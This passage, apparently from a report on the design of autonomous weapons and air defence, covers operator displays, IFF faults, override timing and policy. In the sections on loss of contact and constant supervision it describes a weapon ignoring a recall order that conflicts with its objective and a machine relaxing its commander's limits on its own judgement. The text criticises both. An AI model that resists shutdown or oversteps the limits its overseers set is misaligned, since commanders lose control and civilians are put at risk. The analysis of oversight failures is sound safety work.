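The most widely used guide to what an operator's screen should show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model sorts what an automated system could show its operator into three levels. An "agent" here is any software or robot that chooses its own actions to reach a goal.

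### The SAT model

- **Level 1** covers what the system is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- **Level 2** covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

On an air-defence screen, level 1 would include the firing mode and the track's label. Level 2 would include the speed, flight path and missing IFF reply that produced the label. Level 3 would include when the object will arrive and how likely the label is to be wrong.

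The levels match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, except that a display can skip a level, while a person has to perceive a situation before understanding it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator in a hurry, who may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Air-defence crews are nearly always in a hurry, so this exception may matter more to them than the full model does.

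The model is meant to help operators trust a system as much as it deserves, so a clear view of an unreliable system should make them trust it less. Operators can err by accepting bad advice ("misuse") or rejecting good advice ("disuse"), and a good interface should reduce both errors.

### What the experiments found

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, ran the best-known test. College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through 24 simulated missions. For each, software proposed two plans and recommended one. Eight missions showed only basic information about the plans, eight added the software's reasoning, and eight added both its reasoning and its predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report, made the recommended plan the wrong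 choice.

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that students made better choices as the display showed more information. Misuse and disuse both fell, and trust rose without an increase in workload or response time.

Because predictions and uncertainty appeared together, the experiment could not show which helped. Stowers and colleagues separated them in a follow-up. Performance was best when the display included uncertainty, and Barnes and colleagues report that the gain was clearest when the preferred plan was wrong and the operator had to reject it. But operators took longer to respond. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews this research, also describes a study closer to air defence, in which Helldin and colleagues showed operators how accurate the sensors behind an automatic target classifier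 were. The operators classified more targets correctly, but more slowly and with more effort.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment with a more worrying result. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles after software had recommended one, and the software was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, a fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had counted. With this display, the students accepted correct advice more often but did not reject wrong advice more often. They could have spotted the errors, because any condition the software had overlooked was missing from its graph.

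Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose software gives correct advice in 150 missions and wrong advice in 50. With a basic display, people accept 80 percent of the correct advice and reject 60 percent of the wrong advice, which makes 120 + 30 = 150 good decisions. A fuller display raises acceptance of correct advice to 90 percent and changes nothing else. That makes 135 + 30 = 165 good decisions, raising accuracy from 75 to 82.5 percent. Yet people still follow 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, which in air defence could mean firing on friendly aircraft.

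| Experiment | Accuracy | Trust | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Higher | Higher | No change | No change |
| Stowers and colleagues | Higher | Mixed | No change | Slower |
| Helldin and colleagues | Higher | Higher | Higher | Slower |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Higher, but with no more wrong advice rejected | Higher | Lower | Faster |

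Results from professionals are also mixed. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions by itself. More transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their workload, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the study.

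In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators did several tasks at once while software could take over some of them, depending on the aviators' estimated workload. A display that showed what the automation was doing and why increased their workload, and they understood and predicted the situation better with a plainer display. The display had little effect on trust, which depended more on whether the aviators could choose when to hand over a task. This suggests caution about adding such explanations to busy cockpits, though the display explained the automation's own behaviour and not the identity of an approaching aircraft.

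### What the reviews conclude

In a systematic review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found that transparency generally improved awareness and performance without adding workload, at least when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task and with how designers fitted the information into the display.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. It found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that people depended on the automation more. But when Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in 2023, the results did not show that transparency improves performance on average. The studies differed widely, though, and ten may be too few to show an effect.

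The most recent results are also mixed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two new experiments in which a fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When the team combined these with their earlier studies of the same task, accuracy, speed, workload and trust were all better with the fuller display.

The reviews disagree partly because "transparency" covers everything from a sentence about fog to a panel of graphs. On balance, the evidence supports showing operators more than a bare recommendation. There is much weaker evidence that this helps them catch the machine's mistakes, which is what an air-defence crew most needs to do.

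### When more information makes things worse

Explaining a suggestion can help the operator, but adding one more fact can undo the benefit. In an experiment with RoboLeader, software that helps one person manage a convoy of robots, participants received suggestions to change route. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and others saw the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour". The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age removed the improvement, probably because participants couldn't tell what an hour-old report of fog meant for their route. When participants in a second experiment had information about both routes, the reasons tended to hurt people who were prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

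Designers sometimes compress information to avoid clutter. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that packed five kinds of evidence about trust into its colours and panels. They thought that users would struggle to remember all the combinations, and that icons with different meanings could differ in only one small detail. A workshop reported in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) had already advised keeping displays as simple as the task allows, because striking but irrelevant information distracts users and leads to errors.

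Explanations also take time to read, and people often don't read them. In the experiments reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants saw an AI's suggestion explained by highlighted data, a bar chart or text. Even without the pressure of combat, they often spent very little time on the explanation, and some clearly never looked at it in detail. Tatasciore and colleagues note that time pressure or a second task makes people worse at using automated advice, and that transparency has not offset this.

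Vogl and colleagues recommend letting operators call up details when they want them. When Tatasciore and colleagues tested this, participants asked for the fuller display on 41 percent of missions. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Details on demand can reduce clutter, but designers should therefore show by default any fact that the crew's decision may depend on.

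Explanations can be persuasive but wrong. The software in the 2024 experiment displayed its actual calculation, including its mistakes, which is about as good as an explanation can get. A learned classifier has no such list of steps to display, so its designers often add a second program that estimates which parts of an image or radar track mattered most. That estimate may be inaccurate, and even an accurate one shows what influenced the label but doesn't show whether the label is right. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain AI also add complexity, which can weaken human control.

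The kind of explanation matters too. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a study of physicians by Wanner and colleagues. Physicians had to think hard and reached 55 percent on the performance measure when they saw explanations of how a model worked in general, but needed little effort and reached 81 to 87 percent when the explanations covered the particular case. General explanations may belong in training instead. Pharmer and colleagues told students in advance which factors a ship-steering aid considered, including the rules of the road at sea. The students followed its advice more appropriately and steered more safely than participants in an earlier study. Because these were separate experiments and the aid had also changed, the instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

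### An explanation is not a fault report

Suppose a screen labels a track hostile and gives "no IFF reply" as a reason. This explains the label correctly, but it is badly misleading if the ship's IFF equipment is failing, because the crew would see the same words whether the equipment worked or not. They need a separate report on how well the IFF equipment is working.

A simple calculation shows how much that report can change. Suppose 5 of every 100 aircraft near a ship are hostile, and hostile aircraft never reply. With working equipment, 2 percent of the 95 friendly aircraft also fail to reply, which is about 1.9 aircraft. A silent aircraft is therefore hostile with a probability of

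5 / (5 + 1.9) = 72 percent.

Now suppose a fault loses the replies of half the friendly aircraft, or 47.5 of them. The probability becomes

5 / (5 + 47.5) = 10 percent.

The track, its label and the explanation are the same in both cases. The crew of the Gettysburg were in a similar position because they believed their failing IFF was working.

If a navy can afford only one improvement, reporting sensor faults looks like a better purchase than explaining a classifier's output. Explaining the output is a hard research problem, especially with machine learning, while reporting a sensor's health is often ordinary engineering. For example, a ship can query friendly aircraft whose positions it already knows from another source and count how many reply. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which a decision aid coloured each source of information green, yellow or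 red according to its reliability. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who saw the colours than among people who used the same aid without them.

A health check of the Patriot battery's own equipment would not catch every failure. The British Tornado's IFF failed on the aircraft, so the check could have found no fault.

### Showing doubt instead of one label

A single label doesn't show how strong the evidence was or whether any of it conflicted. On the Vincennes, a hand-entered "F-14" stayed on the large screens while the computer's data showed a climbing aircraft. A display that put "possible F-14" next to "climbing, on an airline route" would have made the conflict visible to everyone in the room, including the captain. We can't know whether this would have changed the outcome, and none of the experiments described here tested this kind of display on an air-defence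 crew. The best indirect support is Stowers and colleagues' finding that people rejected more wrong plans when they could see the uncertainty.

People don't always like displays that show uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that operators performed better with this information, although it seemed to make the interface less usable. A buyer who relies on user satisfaction might therefore reject the safer version.

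Designers often express doubt as a confidence score, but the evidence that these scores help is weaker. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw the software's advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that this meant 90 or 60 percent. When the label was "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates either.

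In an older study of pilots dealing with ice, McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information did reduce automation bias. The results may differ because low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Advice that is right 60 percent of the time still leaves the operator with a difficult decision.

Both experiments used calibrated scores, which match the software's real accuracy. If a classifier's scores are calibrated, about 90 percent of the tracks it scores at 90 percent are hostile. A weapon's scores may stop being calibrated when the proportion of hostile tracks changes. Suppose testers use equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, and the classifier gives a score of 90 percent to 9 percent of the hostile tracks and 1 percent of the friendly ones. Nine in ten tracks with that score are hostile, so the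 score is calibrated. If a ship then uses the classifier where there are 100 hostile tracks and 9,900 friendly ones, 9 hostile tracks and 99 friendly ones will get that score, and only about 8 percent of the tracks scored at 90 percent will be hostile.

Engineers can correct the score if they know the new proportion of hostile tracks, but in a war they would have to guess it. Combat may also never provide enough cases to check the score. Nine ballistic missile attacks, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, would be far too few to show whether a score of 90 percent was right 90 percent of the time.

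People also misread probabilities near the extremes. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 percent looks slight, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest showing operators ranges or graphics instead of a single probability, and giving them special training. In a study of automated air traffic control by Bass and colleagues, graphics showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than the system's overall probability estimate, perhaps because people could see where the uncertainty came from.

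Chen and colleagues also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger gambles when trying to avoid a loss. That advice suits route planning better than air defence, where a "90 percent chance of interception" is encouraging but doesn't show whether the target is an enemy.

### Moral buffers

A screen can give operators accurate information and still make it easier for them to kill without thinking about it. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, warns that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that puts psychological distance between people and the harm they cause. She argues that accountability may erode if computers weaken people's sense that they are the ones acting, and that this is worse when users see the interface as a legitimate authority.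 Operators can then feel that the computer chose the target. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* applies the argument to weapons that don't need constant supervision after launch.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s give some support to the idea that distance matters. Sixty-five percent of participants continued to the maximum voltage when they could not see the person they believed they were shocking, compared with 40 percent when that person was in the same room. The participants were volunteers obeying a scientist, so the figures don't transfer to trained crews.

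The warning applies better to planned strikes than to air-defence shootdowns. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries believed that they or the people they protected were about to die, and nothing suggests that they fired because the target felt unreal. A buffer could still have contributed earlier, for example by making it seem that the computer had already settled a track's identity.

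Designers can describe the action plainly. A control marked "fire missile" is harder to press absent-mindedly than one marked "process track". The interface can state how many people may be aboard the target, avoid looking like a game and record the name of whoever authorises the shot. It can also present the software's label for a target as an estimate, so that operators give it less authority.

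Vivid reminders of death could worsen a frightened crew's decisions, and a crew that hesitates may let a real missile through. A short statement of both possible mistakes seems fairer than a warning about only one. Adding another confirmation box would probably do little. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, observes that organisations turn oversight rules into on-screen prompts, and that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to object. Longo also stresses that software has already filtered, combined and scored whatever operators see. Leaving possible passengers off the screen is therefore also a moral choice by the designer.

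### An illustration: an unknown track and a failing IFF

The following display is hypothetical, no navy has tested it, and its numbers are invented. A warship is protecting a carrier at night while strike aircraft return. The warship's IFF is losing replies. A fast object appears 30 miles away, coming towards the ship, and the IFF receives no reply from it.

| Order | What the crew sees | Reason for the choice |
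|---|---|---|
| 1. Before any track appears | A fixed banner: "IFF DEGRADED: 15 of 30 known friendly aircraft did not reply". The firing mode is next to it. | A missing reply means little if the equipment is failing. Colour-coded reliability helped busy operators in Rovira and colleagues' experiment. |
| 2. As the track appears | The label "unknown", with height, speed and an arrow for climbing or descending, on the large screens | The Vincennes's large screens lacked altitude, and its crew trusted a wrong label. |
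| 3. Immediately afterwards | Up to three facts on each side. For a missile: fast, heading for the ship. For a friend: on the return route, matches an aircraft due back. | Brief reasons helped in the RoboLeader experiment. Showing doubt helped people reject wrong plans in Stowers and colleagues' study. |
| 4. Next to those facts | Seconds left to decide, and what the weapon will do if nobody acts | Chen and colleagues suggest that hurried operators may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. |
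| 5. At the firing control | "If hostile: may hit the carrier. If friendly: 2 crew aboard." | Cummings warns of distance from the consequences, and people judge badly when they see only one kind of loss. |

The display leaves the missing IFF reply out of both lists of facts. The software would normally count the missing reply as evidence of an enemy, but while the banner is showing, the display marks it "not reliable" in grey. It also marks any old reply as out of date, without giving its age in seconds, because a report's age alone confused people in the RoboLeader experiment.

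The interface hides raw IFF codes, the weight the classifier gave each feature and the track's full history behind one button, because they would slow the crew down. Specialists can consult them when there is time. The crew can't hide the banner, and each new watch has to acknowledge it, because the operators who took over on the Gettysburg did not know about the fault.

The screen shows no confidence score either. The crew could get only a rough estimate from the earlier calculation. If 15 of 30 friendly aircraft failed to reply, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 69 percent. If 5 in every 100 aircraft were hostile, a silent track would then have a 7 to 14 percent chance of being hostile. That range helps engineers decide how the software should treat missing replies, but on the screen it could mislead the crew, because it depends on a guess about how many aircraft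 are hostile and ignores everything else known about the track.

An enemy who learned about the banner might jam the IFF before an attack to make the crew hesitate. Crews would also learn to ignore a banner that appeared too often. The navy would have to choose how many missed replies should trigger the banner, weighing the risk to friendly aircraft against the risk to the ship.

Testers could find out whether the design helps by randomly assigning trained crews to the old display or the new one and giving them simulated attacks in which some returning aircraft send no reply. They should count the friendly aircraft shot down separately from the missiles let through. They should also include attacks in which the banner is wrong and the IFF is working, because crews will come to trust the banner too.

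## When can a human override prevent a mistaken attack?

Even an operator with a perfect display has to stop a mistaken attack before it does harm. Human override is any way a person can refuse, interrupt or reverse a weapon's action. Some forms of override require the operator to act before the weapon can fire, while others let it fire unless the operator intervenes.

### Forms of override

The strictest form of override requires a human to approve firing. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets, shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases, works this way. Its software tracks incoming rounds and, as Scharre explains, marks off a sector around each friendly aircraft into which it will not fire. The operator, who doesn't aim the gun, checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button. If the operator hesitates,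 the gun doesn't fire and the round may hit the base. Approval doesn't rule out mistakes, since the crew that shot down the British Tornado also authorised the launch.

With a veto, the weapon shows what it is about to attack and fires unless someone objects in time, as Patriot does in automatic mode. Some weapons also let the operator abort an attack after launch by steering the missile away or destroying it. A shutdown stops the whole system, so it also prevents justified attacks.

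People can also limit in advance where and for how long a weapon may search, or what type of target it may attack. Puscas cites a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross that treats such limits as forms of control alongside supervision during use. These limits don't depend on an operator reacting in time, because they rule out some attacks before the weapon has found a target.

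*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, and so let a doubtful process run. An air-defence crew under attack would have an even stronger reason not to switch everything off. The paper proposes a button that only pauses the machine, which resumes after a preset time. But automatic resumption is risky for a weapon if nobody has found the fault. A pause that covers one track and ends with an alarm and a request for confirmation would suit a weapon better.

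### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and machines with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 it acts without approval. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it judges a report necessary at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

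| Form of override | Closest level | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before firing | 5 | The weapon holds its fire |
| Veto within a time limit | 6 | The weapon fires |
| Abort in flight | 7 | The missile flies on |
| Shutdown | 6 or 7, depending on whether the weapon gives notice of its attacks | The weapon keeps engaging |
| Limits set in advance | Any, including 10 | The weapon attacks whatever it finds within the limits |

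The scale fits only loosely because it describes who decides and who is informed, but not whether anyone can undo the action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. C-RAM is highly automated at every stage except choosing an action, which is at level 5.

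A paper published by STS Roundtable objects that the single scale of automation levels still dominates, although it can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. The paper quotes Sheridan, who was surprised that people had taken the published levels so seriously. C-RAM supports the objection because its automatic no-fire sectors make the operator's decision easier without taking it away.

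### The time budget

An override works only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(stop) < *T*,

where *T* is the time between the first visible sign of the mistake and the moment the harm becomes irreversible. Approval before firing is the exception. If an operator takes too long to approve, no mistaken attack follows, though a real missile may get through.

On 17 April 1999, an American crew over Serbia diverted a missile in time to prevent a mistaken attack. Scharre recounts how their F-15E launched an AGM-130, which a crew member steers using video from a camera in its nose, at the reported position of a mobile radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the missile towards an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed an unmistakable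 Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

Suppose an air-defence battery in automatic mode misidentifies a returning friendly jet as a missile. The battery allows 10 seconds for a veto, then launches an interceptor that needs 15 seconds to reach the jet. The table splits both cases into steps. The missile's 12 seconds and the 9 seconds the crew had used when the officer acted come from the record, and the other figures are illustrative.

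| Step | Missile over Serbia (seconds) | Air-defence battery (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 8 |
| Diagnose | 4 | 12 |
| Decide | 2 | 4 |
| Transmit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 |
| **Total needed** | **11.5** | **27** |
| **Time available** | **12** | **25** |

The battery's operator has barely started to diagnose the problem when the veto period ends. The operator reaches the right decision after 24 seconds, one second before the interceptor hits, but the abort needs three more seconds to take effect. A faster data link could save one second at most. A clear warning that the IFF was failing might halve the time for diagnosis, which would bring the total down to 21 seconds and save the jet. Doubling the veto period would also work, but it would delay the defence against real missiles by 10 seconds.

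A buyer who looks only at the average override time can underestimate how often crews will be too late. If crews need 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds and a normal distribution, about 16 percent of attempts would miss a 25-second limit. For 95 percent to succeed, the limit would have to be about 28 seconds.

New technology can also lengthen the transmission step. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) timed language models that relay an operator's commands to a humanoid robot. With the usual caching, cloud-based models had median delays of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds per command, and in one set-up the slowest 5 percent of commands took 13 seconds or more. With a delay of even 4 seconds, the AGM-130 would have hit the church. The paper concludes that simple monitors on the robot itself must handle urgent stops, which seems right for weapons too.

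Official scores for human control should give credit for a stop button only if the operator has time to press it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates cyber weapons on five dimensions: understanding, prediction, override, time and audit. Override scores 0 if nobody can abort, 0.5 if the abort channel may be unavailable and 1 if it always works. The total is a weighted sum in which override has a weight of 0.30, so a weapon with a perfect abort button would get the full 0.30 even if nobody had time to use it. Multiplying the override and time scores would give zero in that case, which better reflects how useful the button is.

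### How much harm can a weapon do before someone stops it?

An override that comes too late to prevent one mistaken attack may still prevent the next. Scharre bases his account of operational risk on this point. He defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do if it failed, before people regained control. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how long people take to correct the failure, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. A commander also has to count every identical weapon in use, because copies of the same software share the same flaws.

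For a weapon that makes *r* attacks per minute, carries *M* missiles and takes *t* minutes to stop, the number of mistaken attacks by *N* identical units can't exceed

*N* × (the smaller of *r* × *t* and *M*).

| Case (each unit carries 16 missiles) | Attacks per minute | Minutes to regain control | Units | Most mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slow launcher | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| One fast launcher | 10 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
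| Fifty slow launchers | 2 | 3 | 50 | 300 |
| Fifty fast launchers | 10 | 3 | 50 | 800 |
| Fifty fast launchers, stopped sooner | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 250 |

These figures are maximums, which the weapons would reach only if every unit kept finding and misidentifying targets. The fast launcher stops at 16 because it runs out of missiles after 96 seconds, so an operator who needs three minutes to intervene has no effect. Carrying fewer missiles would limit the harm more reliably than asking the operator to respond faster.

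How long a weapon can search and how many targets it can attack matter as much as its speed. Scharre compares weapons that could use the same sensor and software to attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, and its operators may be unable to recall it. A Harpy can destroy only one wrong target, but a hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

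Scharre's strongest point concerns failures that happen together. Suppose 50 human crews each make one mistaken attack every 100 nights, independently of one another. Together they average 0.5 a night, but will make more than five on the same night only about once in 250 years. Now suppose the 50 fast launchers all fail together one night in 2,000 and make 800 mistaken attacks. Their average is lower, at 0.4 a night, so a commander who looked only at the average would choose them, even though that one night could cripple an air force.

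Human crews are not fully independent either, since the Army had trained all its Patriot crews to trust the same software. Scharre still counts the 2003 shootdowns as partial evidence for human supervision because, although people failed to prevent them, the crews could halt their batteries afterwards. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is plausible, because Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But halting the batteries did not remove the danger. According to Hawley, the standby order that followed the loss of the Tornado helped cause the next shootdown.

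### Arkin's responsibility advisor

A person can also override a machine that refuses to fire. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a "responsibility advisor" that handles both this kind of override and the kind that stops an attack. The advisor is part of a larger design by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which software checks each attack against coded versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some of these rules forbid attacks. Others, called obligations, define when the robot must attack, and it may use lethal force only if an obligation applies.

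Before a mission, the advisor takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor presents each obligation in plain language, along with news reports of similar cases and the relevant law. The operator has to accept the obligations one by one.
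4. It presents any prohibitions that are new or have changed since the operator's training, which the operator also has to accept.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

During the mission, the operator can stop the robot from firing at once, alone and without reading any explanation. The design deliberately makes it hard to order the robot to fire when the software forbids it. The advisor lists each rule that the attack would break, and the operator has to acknowledge every one. Two people must authorise the override separately, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, and the system reports it to higher authorities. The operators then take full responsibility, because the robot has become an extension of the people commanding it. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave this option out, so that the system can err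 only by holding its fire.

The advisor is meant to answer Sparrow, who thinks nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a robot does. The argument is that people, including those who write the rules and translate them into code, can openly accept responsibility beforehand. But a typed name has the same weakness as an officer's advance promise to take the blame, because it doesn't make the operator better able to foresee or prevent a mistake. A lieutenant whose commander has ordered the mission may also have little choice about typing their name.

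The advisor does not address miscalculation either. An operator could understand and accept an obligation to shoot down incoming missiles, and the robot would still fire at a friendly jet that its software had mislabelled as a missile. The design also excludes learning systems from its ethical components, except for changes to the rules that people can inspect. However, a learned classifier may be the part most likely to be wrong.

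The override logic has a subtler weakness. The final permission to fire is the "exclusive or" of the software's setting and the operator's override, which means that an override flips whatever the software has chosen:

| Software's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

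If an operator presses override to stop an attack just as the software changes its own setting to "do not fire", the two changes cancel out and the robot can fire. The two-person rule should block this, but only if the program checks at that instant whether the override permits or forbids firing. A separate stop command that always means "do not fire" would be safer.

The evidence for the advisor is thin. Arkin and colleagues had built only part of it, and in their feasibility test an experimenter acted as a new user. The program correctly displayed the rules for two missions, including one where the rules forbade an attack on Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The test didn't show whether a tired operator on a fortieth mission would read the rules before clicking.

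### What should a weapon do when it loses contact?

Operators cannot override a weapon that has lost its link to them, so its designers have to choose what it does by default, and each choice puts different people at risk.

| Default | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|
| Continue to an approved target | People near the target, if the situation has changed since someone approved it |
| Continue and look for new targets | Civilians and friendly forces anywhere within the weapon's reach |
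| Hold fire | The people the weapon was protecting |
| Return to base | People along the route and at the base, if the weapon is damaged or an enemy follows it |
| Self-destruct | Anyone underneath, and the force that loses the weapon |

Scharre describes three types of rules for using force after a weapon loses its communications link. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack any new target it finds.

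Under a fail-deadly default, an operator-supervised weapon can keep attacking after it loses its link, so an enemy who jams the link also ends the supervision. If the weapon holds fire instead, an enemy can jam the link to stop it from firing. For an attack drone, that usually means a missed target, which a commander can accept more easily than a dead civilian, but for a ship's missile defences it could mean losing the ship. However, the ship's crew is on board, connected to the weapon by wires and able to disable it by hand, so a default for a broken radio link is much less necessary.

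Scharre doubts that armed forces need offensive weapons that fail deadly. He expects capable forces to keep a short-range, jam-resistant link to a person in a nearby vehicle. If Ukrainian investigators are right that the Zaporizhzhia drone's makers avoided jamming by making it impossible to recall, the drone is evidence against that expectation. Some designers might also cut the link to keep hackers out, but Scharre calls this a strange choice because malware could still get in during maintenance, and nobody could then retake control.

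Self-destruction prevents the enemy from capturing and studying the weapon. But an explosion over a town could kill the people the default was meant to spare.

Even with a working link, an operator cannot stop an attack if the weapon no longer responds to commands. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warns that a hacker or a fault could disable a software "kill switch" along with everything else. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes another way to lose control, the "stop button problem", in which commanders try to recall a weapon whose objective is to "defend at all costs", and the system ignores the order because it conflicts with that objective. This can happen only if the recall order goes through the same software that pursues the objective. A separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism avoids the problem, at least on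 a weapon that someone can reach by wire or by a protected radio channel.

### Does someone have to watch all the time?

Critics think a veto that must be used in a hurry gives a person little more than formal control. Hawley and Puscas both consider it unreasonable to expect an operator to stay vigilant for long periods. Scharre compares such a supervisor to an inattentive driver of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic, whose ability to grab the wheel he calls "merely the illusion of control". Worse, the veto could turn the operator into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

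In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on constant supervision because they think it wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on a continuous communications link, which an enemy will attack. They propose that commanders treat a machine somewhat as they treat a subordinate under "mission command". The commander states the mission's purpose, sets limits and says when the machine must report back, and the machine works out the rest.

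The term "meaningful human command" comes from S. K. Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that people write "advance control directives" for weapons. Devitt modelled these on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

Limits set in advance on a drone's search area and time can greatly reduce the risk of mistaken attacks, even when no supervisor is watching or communications are jammed. Suppose civilian vehicles that a drone would mistake for targets appear at 0.04 per square kilometre per hour. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two and a half hours will meet about 10 of them. If the commander allows it only 20 square kilometres and half an hour, the expected number falls to 0.4.

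Defenders of supervision can reply that limits reflect only what the commander knew when setting them. A refugee convoy may enter the area ten minutes later. Puscas notes that supervision lets people intervene when circumstances no longer match the plan, and Scharre values human operators because they can respond to situations nobody programmed for.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional mission that unintentionally shows its main difficulty. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report but has no signal, so it takes the detour, and the commander's approval arrives when it is already partway along.

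In the paper's example, the ambulance relaxes the commander's constraints to serve the wider purpose of the mission. The paper presents this as good judgement by the machine, and for an ambulance it probably is. A weapon that did the same could pursue a target outside its permitted area because it had lost contact and destroying the target served the commander's purpose. That is close to what Scharre calls fail-deadly, although the paper's description sounds more reassuring.

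Hepworth and colleagues also argue that someone always remains responsible, because a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment. Their argument, like Himmelreich's, identifies who gave the order, but it doesn't show whether that person could have foreseen how the machine would interpret it. They accept that shared understanding between people and machines is still an open research problem.

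The time available to intervene suggests how to divide the work between the operator and the commander. When the operator has minutes, as with a slow drone approaching a building, requiring their approval before each attack is practical and catches changes that preset limits did not anticipate. When the operator has only seconds, the commander's limits on area, duration and target type matter more than the operator's veto. The software must not be able to relax those limits on its own, even if a weapon that loses its link then has to turn back just short of a real enemy.

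## What do military policy and treaty talks require of design?

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon may not extend these limits itself. If it can't meet them, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. A drone that lost contact and left its permitted area to pursue a target would break this rule, even if the pursuit served the commander's purpose.

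### The duties in Directive 3000.09

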